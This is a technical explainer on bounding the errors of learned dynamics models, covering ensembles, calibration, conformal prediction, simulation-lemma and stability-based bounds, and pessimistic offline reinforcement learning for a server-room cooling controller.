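A prediction can be wrong because the plant is noisy, so the same state and action lead to slightly different temperatures each time (*aleatoric* uncertainty). It can also be wrong because the records contained too little information about the situation (*epistemic* uncertainty). A controller can keep a fixed margin for measured noise, but epistemic uncertainty may be greatest in states that the records don't contain.

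An *ensemble*, several models trained on the same records, can estimate the two separately. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe the usual form:

1. Draw a new training set for each model by picking rows from the records at random, so that some rows appear twice and others not at all.
2. Train one neural network on each set, with different random starting weights. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state.
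3. Give every network the same state and action.
4. Read the spreads that the networks predict as noise, and the disagreement between their means as ignorance.

Suppose five networks predict cold-aisle temperatures of 23.8, 24.0, 24.1, 24.2 and 24.4°C, each with a spread of 0.2°C. The standard deviation of the five means is also 0.2°C. Variances add, so the total spread is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28°C. The average prediction of 24.1°C is about three spreads below the limit.

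A model's noise estimate depends on the formula used to train it. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) built a five-member ensemble for the ANYmal D and took its low noise estimate to mean that the robot's surroundings were nearly free of randomness. Singh examined the published code and found another reason for the low estimate, which is that the code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value. On average, that penalty equals the squared error of the mean plus the square of the predicted spread, so training drives the spread towards zero however noisy the robot is. On artificial data with known noise, the same formula gave a spread 22 times too small.

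### Checking calibration

A predicted spread is *calibrated* if the errors are as large as it implies. To check this, the engineer divides the size of each held-out error by its predicted spread. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of the results should fall below one and about 95% below two. The engineer also checks whether larger spreads go with larger errors by computing a rank correlation, which is 1 if the spreads and errors have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

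The ensemble of Li and colleagues (later versions of the paper are titled *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model...*) shows why both checks matter. Its five members take as input the last 32 steps of a robot that acts 50 times a second. Li and colleagues observed that disagreement among the members followed the trend of the error as rollouts grew longer, and proposed it as a measure of trust, but gave no correlation. They then used data collected on the physical robot to train a walking policy, with a penalty for disagreement, and ran it on the robot. For the result on the robot, they give a video but no count of trials or falls. In an earlier experiment, a penalty weight of 1 worked, while policies with a weight of 0.5 or less often fell or collided and those with a weight of 2 or more mostly stood still.

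Singh tested the published ensemble on ten recordings, whose format suggests they came from a simulator. Over the first 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, so it was a very good indicator of where the model was less accurate. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one spread. The spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps.

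This was partly because the code fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member, which kept the members from drifting apart as their errors grew. When each member continued from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. Singh also tried correcting the spread with a separate multiplier for each horizon, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth. This restored the 68% figure, but at 100 steps only 84% of errors fell within two spreads, because large errors, which matter most for a temperature limit, were more common than in a normal distribution. A training penalty can work with a good ranking and a tuned weight, but a safety margin in degrees needs the right scale.

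Another recent hardware test supports ensembles as a training tool. Frauenknecht and colleagues propose using a model only where disagreement is low, and ending a rollout once too much uncertainty has accumulated. *Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) applies this method to the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot. After 11 minutes of driving, including one minute of manual driving at the start, the robot averaged 0.5 m/s around a track, compared with 0.15 m/s for the existing predictive controller steered by joystick. This was a single training run, and neither paper reports how often errors stayed within the predicted spread. The robot also kept collecting data with each new policy, which could correct the model's errors during training. A server-room model trained only on old records can't be corrected this way before the controller starts.

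### When every member is wrong in the same way

Ensemble members trained on the same records share the gaps in those records. Infinitely many plants fit the log in which every action followed a = −0.4s. If five linear models start with A and B near zero and adjust them step by step to reduce the squared error, all five end near A = 0.60 and B = −0.24. They fit the log and agree closely, but they have the wrong sign for the cooling. Resampling the rows makes no difference, because every row follows the same rule.

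Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, observed a similar failure in a simulated task where a robot pushes a block. They had trained three image-based models with a single level of friction. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. The models had learned to ignore how the block moved between images, so they had no information about friction that could make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. But the gap between each prediction and the next observation doubled on the slippery floor. That gap can serve as an alarm in a running plant, though only after the step has happened.

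Away from the training data, disagreement indicates error better in some models than in others. In one family of five image-based models, Vakalis found that the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions from a trained policy but only 0.027 for random actions. Disagreement remained informative in two other families, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 over a range of conditions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that in long rollouts of another image-based design, disagreement can shrink while the predictions move further from the truth. These figures don't transfer to a server-room model, because it reads temperatures directly, but low disagreement alone is not good evidence of a small error there either.

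### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from measured errors and works with any model. The engineer computes the size of the model's error on each of n cases not used in training, then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target error rate α, the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.6°C, a band of 0.6°C either side of a new prediction will contain the true temperature with probability at least 90%.

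This guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The argument doesn't require normally distributed errors or a good model, but the margin will be wide if the model is bad.

The smallest error rate that n cases can certify is 1/(n + 1). A lower rate would require the error at rank n + 1, which doesn't exist, so the margin becomes infinite. Certifying a 5% error rate therefore takes at least 19 cases, and certifying 1% takes at least 99.

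In the server room, the engineer cannot count each five-minute step as a case, because successive errors are similar. Singh counts whole recordings for the same reason. If each day is a case, scored by its largest error in any cold aisle, the six held-out months provide 184 cases, and the engineer can certify a rate of 0.54% a day. That rate still allows the error to exceed the margin on about two days a year. To show, by adding up the daily rates, that the chance of any such day in a year is below 5%, the engineer would need 7,299 days of data, or 20 years.

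The rule of three gave 60 years for a 5% annual rate because it is calculated at 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee has no separate confidence level. It is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, some of which give margins that are too narrow. With 19 cases, the largest error covers 95% of new cases on average, but at 95% confidence the engineer can claim only 85% coverage.

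A new controller breaks exchangeability because it leads to different states and actions. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect using a prediction model and 192 recorded movements of a physical Franka robot arm. They set 90% margins on samples that favoured small movements and tested them on samples that favoured large ones. Under the strongest shift, the margins covered only 55.0% of cases, although neither the arm nor the model had changed.

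Coverage returned to about 91% when each calibration case was weighted by how much more often it occurs under the new conditions than under the old, but the 500 calibration draws then carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling old movements, so every movement in the test also appeared in the calibration data. A server-room engineer would have to estimate, before the new policy has run, how often it will visit each state. If the operators never took an action that the new policy takes, the records contain no case of it to reweight.

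### What the theory asks for

Theorems that connect a model's accuracy to a policy's behaviour use a different measure of error from these tests. Luo and colleagues point out that the classical result, the simulation lemma, depends on the largest error over all states and actions, whereas training minimises only the average error. Frauenknecht and colleagues give a bound that depends on the largest error only over the region where the policy uses the model. The new policy largely determines that region, and few of the held-out records may come from it.

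The theorems also measure error as a distance between probability distributions. They usually use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event and is at most 1. Suppose the next temperature has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2°C, and the model predicts the right spread but a mean 0.1°C too high. The RMSE is 0.22°C and the total variation distance is 0.20. In a plant where the noise is only 0.02°C, the same bias gives an RMSE of 0.10°C but a total variation distance of 0.99. A model can therefore have a lower RMSE, the measure engineers usually report, and a larger total variation distance.

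Nobody can compute this distance directly, because the plant's true distribution is unknown. Frauenknecht and colleagues use ensemble disagreement as a substitute and assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the plant. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives an error band that holds at every state with high probability, but it assumes a known limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be. The records cannot confirm that limit for states the logging policy never visited, so for those states it has to come from physical knowledge or new tests.

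## Turning model error into a bound on behaviour

An engineer may know how far the dynamics model is from the plant over a single control step, but the owner needs to know how much the policy's behaviour in the real room could differ from its behaviour in the model over a day or a year. Several theorems use the one-step error to bound this longer-term difference. Some of the bounds are too large to rule anything out, and most depend on quantities that operating records cannot supply.

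### The simulation lemma

The oldest of these theorems is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. It compares how the same policy performs in the plant and in the model, starting from the same state. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the expected total discounted reward that the policy collects from there on, so it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. Let e be the largest L1 distance, over all states and actions, between the plant's distribution of next states and the model's, so that the total variation distance is at most e/2.

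The proof compares the two values one step at a time:

1. In the plant, the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The same holds in the model, with the model's own probabilities and values.
2. The reward now is the same in both, so it cancels. The remaining gap comes from wrong probabilities for the next states and wrong values for those states.
3. Every value lies within 1/(2(1 − γ)) of the middle of its range, so wrong probabilities change the average by at most e/(2(1 − γ)).
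4. Wrong values change the average by at most Δ, the largest value gap at any state.
5. Both effects lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies them. This gives Δ ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.02, the bound is 99. A policy with a perfect score of 100 in the model could therefore score 1 in the plant, although the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step. The bound is this large because its denominator contains 1 − γ squared. If the model also predicts the reward, with an error of up to r, the bound grows by r/(1 − γ), which Luo and colleagues consider mild by comparison. In the server room this term is zero, because a known formula computes the reward from temperatures and settings.

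The classical lemma assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends it to policies that also use the history. The server-room policy may need the history, since chilled water takes 15 minutes to affect an aisle.

### The tight form

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the classical proof of the lemma overcounts misplaced probability. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the proof adds another 1% to the total every step. The total reaches 100% after 100 steps and keeps growing, even though there is no more probability to misplace.

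Their proof tracks the *overlap* of two distributions, which is the probability that they share. To compute it, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each next state and add these up. For one step the overlap is at least 1 − e/2. Of whatever probability the plant and model still share at one step, they share at least a fraction 1 − e/2 at the next, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. Only the remainder can produce different rewards, and these differ by at most 1. The value gap is therefore at most the sum of γᵗ(1 − (1 − e/2)ᵗ) over all t, which equals

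1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)).

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.02 this is about 50 out of 100.

A two-state example attains the bound exactly. In the plant, a state with reward 1 leads back to itself forever. In the model, the same state has probability e/2 at each step of moving to a dead end with reward 0. The state's value is 100 in the plant and 50.3 in the model. The theorem is symmetric in plant and model, so the two can swap roles. The plant would then break down permanently after 8 hours and 20 minutes on average, while the model predicted no breakdown.

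The two formulas nearly agree for small errors. At e = 0.0002 they give 0.99 and 0.98, and Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is the best linear approximation near zero. The tight form therefore helps most at larger errors, where the bound is already too large to use.

Suppose the model predicts that the new policy will earn 5 points more than the old one, whose value the owner knows from the records. To guarantee any gain, the bound must be below 5, which requires e/2 to be below about 0.0005. If the temperature noise has a standard deviation of 0.2°C, a constant model bias of 0.0003°C is enough to push e/2 above that limit, and plant sensors cannot resolve a difference that small.

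*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that further progress has to come from how engineers train the model, because the analysis can't give a tighter bound. That is true if only e is known about the plant, but physical knowledge of the plant can still rule out the two-state example.

### The probability of a violation

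The room's safety claim limits the probability of any violation in a year. The overlap argument covers this case too, without discounting. Consider complete runs of H steps. The plant and the model share at least (1 − e/2)^H of the probability over such runs, and a shared run contains a violation in both or in neither. The two violation probabilities therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − e/2)^H.

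Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, state the general principle that if a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average in the plant and its average in the model differ by at most the total variation distance between the plant's and the model's distributions of whole runs.

The formula with H comes from formal verification, which proves properties of systems using mathematical models. Researchers in this field often replace a large model with a smaller equivalent one. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains that exact equivalence is fragile, because an infinitesimal change in one probability can destroy it. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) instead allows a tolerance at each step, which corresponds to e/2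 here, and proves the bound by induction on the length of the run. It also shows that no smaller bound holds in general, using an example in which one state never leads to failure and the other leads to it with probability e/2 at every step.

If the owner sets aside one percentage point of the 5% annual limit for model error, the table gives the largest e/2 allowed. The last column converts that value into a constant bias in a single predicted temperature, again assuming noise of 0.2°C.

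| Period | Steps | Largest permitted e/2 | Equivalent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0004°C |
| One day | 288 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00002°C |
| One year | 105,120 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000005°C |

For a model with a bias of 0.1°C, and hence a total variation distance of about 0.20, the bound reaches 93% within an hour.

Operating records cannot realistically confirm the annual figure. Even if an observer could flag every step at which the plant's behaviour differed from the model's, the rule of three would require about 31 million steps without a flag, or some 300 years of records. Real records contain no such flags, because a reading of 24.1°C is possible under both the right distribution and a slightly wrong one.

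Using the model saves no data compared with testing the controller directly. A direct trial would also need 3/0.01 = 300 years without a violation to show that the annual probability of a violation is below 1%.

A shorter control step doesn't help either, since it increases the number of steps in the year and reduces the permitted error per step in proportion. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) finds the same inverse relation between permitted error and time when there are no discrete steps. According to the paper, such bounds approach 1 over time because they assume the maximum error at every moment.

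The bound is useful when the horizon is short and the step error is known by construction. Bian and Abate replaced a weather process, whose equations they knew, with a simplified version and computed the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. The bound on the error in that probability was 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004. An engineer could use the bound to simplify a server-room model that is already trusted, but not to establish that the model should be trusted.

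The step error also has to cover every relevant detail of the next state. Bian and Abate show that a looser definition, which compares probabilities only for certain groups of states, gives no useful bound on behaviour. They construct two states whose difference under that definition can be made arbitrarily small, although one reaches a marked state within two steps and the other never does. In the server room, a model could correctly predict how often an aisle stays between 20 and 25°C while failing to distinguish 20°C from 24.9°C.

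### Averaging over the states that the policy visits

A single badly modelled state makes e large, even if the policy almost never visits it. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value gap is at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900.

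Suppose the model's total variation distance from the plant is 0.001 in normal conditions and 0.5 when a cooling unit is out. The worst-case bound must use 0.5, so even its tight form gives 98 out of 100. If a unit is out 1% of the time, the average distance is 0.006. Using that average lowers the bound to 59, which is still too large to base any decision on.

The average can be taken over the states the policy visits in the plant, as in Jiang's version, or over those it visits in the model, as in one by Foster and Rakhlin. The engineer can find the states visited in the model by simulation, but the plant may never have been in them, so there may be no recorded outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. The states the policy visits in the plant, and the outcomes there, can be observed only after the policy has started running.

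The corresponding bound on the probability of a violation is the sum of the average errors at each step, so the average error per step over a year must still be below about 10⁻⁷. Averaging allows larger errors in rare states, but it does not relax the limit on the total error.

Total variation also gives all misplaced probability the same weight, whatever the consequences. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which one decision matters far more than all others. A model that is wrong only at that decision has a lower prediction error than a model that is wrong everywhere else, but it leads to a worse policy. In the server room, a decision made in the half hour after a cooling unit fails could matter this much. The exact expression behind the lemma does weight each error by its effect on future value, and Jiang notes that it is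 a tighter measure than total variation.

### The coverage ratio

To use errors measured on the records, the engineer needs to compare the new policy's behaviour with the logging policy's. For each combination of state and action, the engineer divides how often the new policy visits it by how often it appears in the records. The largest quotient is the coverage ratio C. The model's average error under the new policy is then at most C times its average error on the log.

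Suppose the fans ran below 60% of full speed in 0.2% of the records, and the new policy would run them there 40% of the time. If the mix of conditions is otherwise the same, C is 200. An average total variation distance of 0.001 on the log then allows an average of up to 0.2 under the new policy. The average reaches 0.2 if the model is perfect at high fan speeds and has a distance of 0.5 at low ones. The low-speed records are so rare that they barely raise the average on the log.

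If the new policy ever uses a setting that the records don't contain, C is infinite and there is no bound. The ratio is also infinite for a new rule a = −1.2s in the aisle whose log always followed a = −0.4s, because the two rules choose different actions at every temperature except the setpoint. The infinite ratio reflects a real danger, because one of the plants that fit this log becomes unstable under the new rule.

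The ratio can be finite if other knowledge excludes some of the candidate plants. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage over a set of candidate models as the largest ratio of a candidate's average squared error under the new policy to its average squared error on the log. This is never larger than the largest quotient of visit frequencies, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a setpoint test has established that B = 0.5 in the aisle. A candidate that fits the log must then have A close to 0.9, so it also predicts well under the new rule at similar temperatures, even though nobody has used that rule. *ARMOR* assumes that the set of candidates includes the plant, so the assessor has to judge whether it does.

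Luo and colleagues present another version that avoids C by adding a penalty for how much the new policy differs from the logging policy. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and infinite if the new policy takes actions that the logging policy never takes. For γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 28,000 times the square root of the largest divergence at any state, so it stays below 100 only if that divergence is below 0.0000125. If operators varied a fan setting at random with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the new policy could move the average setting by only 0.02 points, which is too little to save any energy.

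### A policy chosen after seeing the model

Ordinary statistical checks assume that the engineer picks the policy before testing the model on it. Here the algorithm picks the policy because the model predicts a high score for it, and Vemula and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which policies chosen this way exploited the model's errors.

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 candidate policies, far fewer than a training algorithm searches. All have a true value of 50, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will typically be about 56.5, so the chosen policy will appear 6.5 points better than it is. 95% confidence intervals for each policy don't prevent this, because about 50 of the 1,000 intervals will miss the true value, and the optimiser tends to choose a policy whose interval is too high.

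A bound that holds for all policies at once, such as the worst-case simulation lemma, avoids this problem because it applies no matter when or why the algorithm chose the policy. Lobel and Parr count the lemma's gap twice when comparing the chosen policy with the best possible one, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. At e = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the chosen policy could therefore fall short of the best by 99.5 points out of 100. Only the overvaluation matters for the safety claim, so the violation bound doesn't need to be doubled.

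Averaged errors need more care, because the average depends on the policy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) starts from a bound that contains the model's average error under the chosen policy, then replaces that error with the average under whichever policy makes it largest. The resulting bound holds for any policy later optimised in the model, whatever the reward. With γ = 0.99, it excludes nothing unless the largest average error, measured as a distance, is below 0.0025. The paper's algorithm can collect new data where it estimates the error to be large. An owner with a fixed set of records can only restrict the policy during training so that it stays where the data are.

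### When the plant damps its own errors

All the bounds so far assume that a wrong prediction may have permanent consequences, as in the two-state example. When cooling an aisle, the controller can usually correct the effects of a wrong prediction. If the air is 0.1°C warmer than predicted, the controller cools it a little more and the difference shrinks.

Suppose the policy controls two copies of an aisle with the same disturbances, and each step multiplies any difference between their temperatures by at most L. Let d be the largest error, in degrees, of the model's one-step prediction under this policy. After one step, the model and the plant are at most d apart. After two steps, they are at most Ld + d apart, because the first error is multiplied by at most L and the second step adds an error of at most d. After k steps, the gap is at most d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). If L is below 1, this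 bound never exceeds d/(1 − L).

The table uses a step error of 0.1°C.

| L | Gap after one hour | Gap after four hours | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33°C | 0.33°C | 0.33°C |
| 0.9 | 0.72°C | 0.99°C | 1.0°C |
| 0.99 | 1.1°C | 3.8°C | 10°C |
| 1 | 1.2°C | 4.8°C | none |
| 1.05 | 1.6°C | 19°C | none |

With L = 0.7, the bound is the same after a year as after an hour, but with L = 1.05 it grows exponentially and is useless within a few hours. *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) derives the same exponential growth in continuous time and notes that the bound is therefore not useful over long periods.

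*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the result for plants with random noise. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A constant bias of 0.1°C gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1°C, however small the noise. Total variation, by contrast, equals 1 whenever two distributions have no outcome in common, even if they are only a hundredth of a degree apart. The paper also shows that its bound is exact for a noise-free linear model.

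For the model with a bias of 0.1°C and noise of 0.2°C, the temperatures never differ by more than 0.33°C at L = 0.7. If a change of 1°C alters the reward by at most 0.05 under the policy, the rewards differ by at most 0.017 per step and the values by at most 1.7 out of 100. The tight simulation lemma gives a bound of 95 for the same model. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a general formula of this type, in which 1 − γL replaces one of the two factors 1 − γ. At L = 0.7, 1 − γL is 31 times larger than 1 − γ.

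If the model reproduces the noise correctly and its temperatures stay within 0.33°C of the plant's, the plant can exceed 25°C only in runs where the model exceeds 24.67°C. The plant's annual probability of a violation is therefore at most the model's annual probability of exceeding 24.67°C. An engineer can estimate the model's probability by simulating thousands of years of operation, which takes only computing time.

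### What an engineer must know to claim L

The damping has to come from the plant and the new policy together. The theorem of Asadi and colleagues and a short proof for noise-free models in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) both cover a fixed sequence of actions. But a controller reacts to the temperature, so when the temperatures in the plant and the model diverge, its actions do too. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) accounts for this by requiring γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_f limits how strongly the next state reacts to changes in state and action, and L_π limits how strongly the policy reacts to the state.

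This condition is safe but can be far too strict. For the aisle with A = 0.9 and B = 0.5 under the rule a = −0.4s, L_f is 0.9 and L_π is 0.4. The condition gives 0.99 × 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.25 and fails, even though the aisle follows s' = 0.7s and is comfortably stable. The general formula adds the policy's reaction to the plant's, but in this aisle the reaction cancels part of the deviation. An engineer can get a less strict condition by analysing the whole loop with the correct signs.

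The loop may also lose its damping when cooling is most needed, because the policy can't react to further warming once the fans are at full speed and the valves are fully open. The aisle with A = 0.9 then has L = 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the possible gap grows from 0.33°C towards 1°C. A sound safety claim therefore has to be based on the value for the hottest permitted afternoon.

With several aisles, L also depends on how the engineer measures distance. Suppose a deviation in each of two aisles shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step, but half of the second aisle's deviation is also added to the first at each step. If distance means the larger of the two deviations, L is 1.2 and the bound fails, although both deviations die out. If the engineer divides the first aisle's deviation by three before comparing, L becomes 0.87. With step errors of 0.1°C in both aisles, the bound for the first aisle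 is then 2.25°C, whereas the largest possible gap is 0.89°C. Finding a good measure of distance for 11 cooling units takes considerable work. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) requires such a measure, called a contraction metric, and a limit on the model's error throughout a bounded region of states. The engineer must also show that the room stays in that region.

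An engineer can calculate L for the learned model, since its equations are available, and can use that value if d covers the model's errors at the states the plant visits under the new policy. If d covers only the states in the model's own rollouts, L has to be the plant's. For example, take the log with the rule a = −0.4s, and suppose the learned model has A = 0.9 and B = 0.5, while the true plant has A = 0.5 and B = −0.5. The model's error on the log is zero. Under the new rule a = −1.2s, the model has L = 0.3. An engineer who combined that L with the error from the log would calculate that the gap stays at zero, but the real aisle follows s' = 1.1s and overheats.

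*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) makes the same point about policies that copy an expert. Errors don't build up if the policy keeps the plant stable in a suitable sense, but a learner that is unsure of the plant's dynamics can't ensure this stability. For a linear plant, by the theorem of van Waarde and colleagues, data logged under one fixed linear feedback rule are not enough on their own to show that L is below 1 for any other linear feedback rule.

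Sampling alone can't establish the value of L. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) estimates it for neural-network models of several simulated tasks. Bhand and Joshi took 240 random pairs of states, ran each pair forward for 20 steps with the same actions, and divided the final distance by the initial one. For a pendulum, the 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.51. Extra training on multi-step predictions lowered it to 1.74, which is still equivalent to growth of almost 3% per step. For a pole balanced on a cart, it stayed near 3. Both tasks can be unstable without a controller, so the ratio could well be lower for a server room. But Bhand and Joshi stress that even a sampled value below 1 would not certify the bound. One pair in 20 can exceed the 95th percentile, and the pairs test only the model, not the real system.

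### What an engineer must know to claim d

The value d must bound the step error even at settings that are rare or absent in the records. *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (2021) starts from the error at a recorded point and adds an allowance for the distance from it. Suppose the model is off by 0.05°C at the nearest record, and the new policy sets the fan 10 percentage points lower. If the plant's next temperature and the model's each change by at most 0.02°C per percentage point, the error can grow by at most 0.04°C per percentage point, so at the new setting it is at most 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45°C. At L = 0.7, the accumulated gap can then reach 1.5°C.

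The engineer can calculate the model's sensitivity, but the plant's sensitivity has to come from physics or tests. A heat balance, for example, can give an upper bound on how much a change in airflow warms an aisle in five minutes. Finding this bound is much easier than comparing the model's probabilities with the plant's. But a bound that holds for every fan, valve and server load will probably be well above the typical error.

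Rare large errors are the hardest to rule out. If d is only the largest error in two years of held-out steps, the next year may contain a larger one. Showing from data alone that the chance of any such step in a year is below 1% would again take about 300 years of data. But one larger error need not break the temperature limit. At L = 0.7 and d = 0.1°C, a safety margin of 1°C can absorb a single error of 0.77°C, nearly eight times d. The engineer therefore needs strong evidence only against very large errors, and arguments from physical limits are most convincing for errors of that size.

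A failed cooling unit changes both L and d, so it needs its own analysis. If an aisle has L = 0.7 with all units running and 0.95 with one out, the limit on the gap rises from 0.33°C to 2°C even if d stays at 0.1°C. The claim for the room allows for one failed unit, so the 2°C limit applies.

### Which bounds an owner can use

The table applies the bounds to one model, with a constant bias of 0.1°C, noise of 0.2°C, γ = 0.99 and L = 0.7.

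| Bound | Result | Can the owner check it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical simulation lemma | About 2,000 points out of 100 | No, it needs the largest distance at any state | Vacuous |
| Tight form of Lobel and Parr | 95 points out of 100 | No, for the same reason | Almost vacuous |
| Violation within one hour | Probability off by up to 93% | No, for the same reason | Almost vacuous |
| Violation within one year | Probability off by up to 100% | No, for the same reason | Vacuous |
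| Average error times C | Depends on C, infinite for unrecorded settings | Partly, by comparing planned settings with the log | Useful as a warning |
| Stability-based bound | Temperature off by up to 0.33°C at any time | Partly, through tests and physical limits | Informative if L and d hold |

A more accurate model would improve the first four results, but not enough to support a claim covering a full year. Even a bias of 0.001°C gives a total variation distance of 0.002, at which the violation bound reaches 44% within a day. The stability-based bound for the same bias is 0.0033°C.

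The coverage ratio, C, is most useful before anyone relies on a numerical bound. If C is infinite or in the hundreds for some setting, the owner knows which setting to test or forbid. A small C is weaker evidence, because the engineer has to estimate from the model how often the new policy will visit each setting.

The owner can also check the assumptions behind the stability-based bound while the controller runs. If a five-minute prediction is off by more than d, the owner learns that the bound no longer holds, possibly while the aisle is still well below 25°C. The owner gets no such warning if the value of e/2 is wrong, because no single temperature reading can show that it is.

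## Training the controller to stay where the model can be trusted

Every bound on the policy's behaviour depends on which states the policy drives the room into, and the training algorithm determines those states. Without safeguards, training tends to lead to bad ones, because it favours policies whose performance the model overestimates. This is called *model exploitation*.

More training can make a controller perform worse. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots inside a learned model without any safeguard. On three of the robots, real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. A plant owner would not notice the fall, because it does not show up inside the model.

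Most remedies are forms of *pessimism*, which means penalising or forbidding actions whose predicted outcome the records do not support.

### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong. The penalised reward is r − λu, where u estimates the model's error for a given state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm has four steps:

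1. Fit an ensemble of models to the records.
2. Start short rollouts from recorded states, with the current policy choosing the actions.
3. Replace the reward r at each step with r − λu.
4. Improve the policy using these rollouts and the recorded rows, then return to step 2.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a wrong prediction can change the future value by at most 99u, where u is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the model and the plant. The theory therefore sets λ to 99. With this λ, a policy's penalised score in the model is never higher than its true score in the plant. This holds for all policies at once, so the optimiser cannot find an exception through a more thorough search.

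The new policy's true score is at least its penalised score, which is at least the penalised score of any other policy π, because the algorithm chose the policy that maximises the penalised score. The model may undervalue π by up to λ times the total discounted u along π's rollouts in the model, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The new policy's true score is therefore at least π's true score minus 2λ times that total.

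If π is the logging policy, this guarantee limits how much worse the learned controller can do than the old one. Suppose u averages 0.001 along the logging policy's rollouts, which corresponds to a temperature bias of about 0.0005°C in the server room. The total discounted u is then 0.1, and the permitted loss is 2 × 99 × 0.1, or about 20 points out of 100. The guarantee covers only the total reward, so a policy could satisfy it by saving energy while overheating an aisle more often.

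### Whether ensembles meet the condition

The theorem holds only if u is at least as large as the true error at every state and action. For u, Yu and colleagues use the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts. They say this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to choose. A predicted spread mainly describes noise in the plant, so it can be small in situations the records don't cover. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), the later version of the ANYmal D paper by Li and colleagues, penalises epistemic uncertainty instead.

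Disagreement among the members does not meet the condition either. In Singh's tests, that ensemble's disagreement was far smaller than its errors. A larger λ can correct an error estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but not one that is zero where the model is wrong. The five linear models fitted to data logged under the aisle's single rule all have the wrong sign for the effect of cooling on temperature, and they differ so little that their penalty is almost zero. A controller trained on them would cut the cooling when the aisle gets warm, because the models predict that this saves energy and lowers the temperature.

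*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the true model error in simulated tasks. The penalties tracked the model error more closely than they tracked distance from the data, and some were low far from any record. This helps performance, because a model can be right about situations that nobody recorded, but a low penalty is therefore not evidence that the records support an action.

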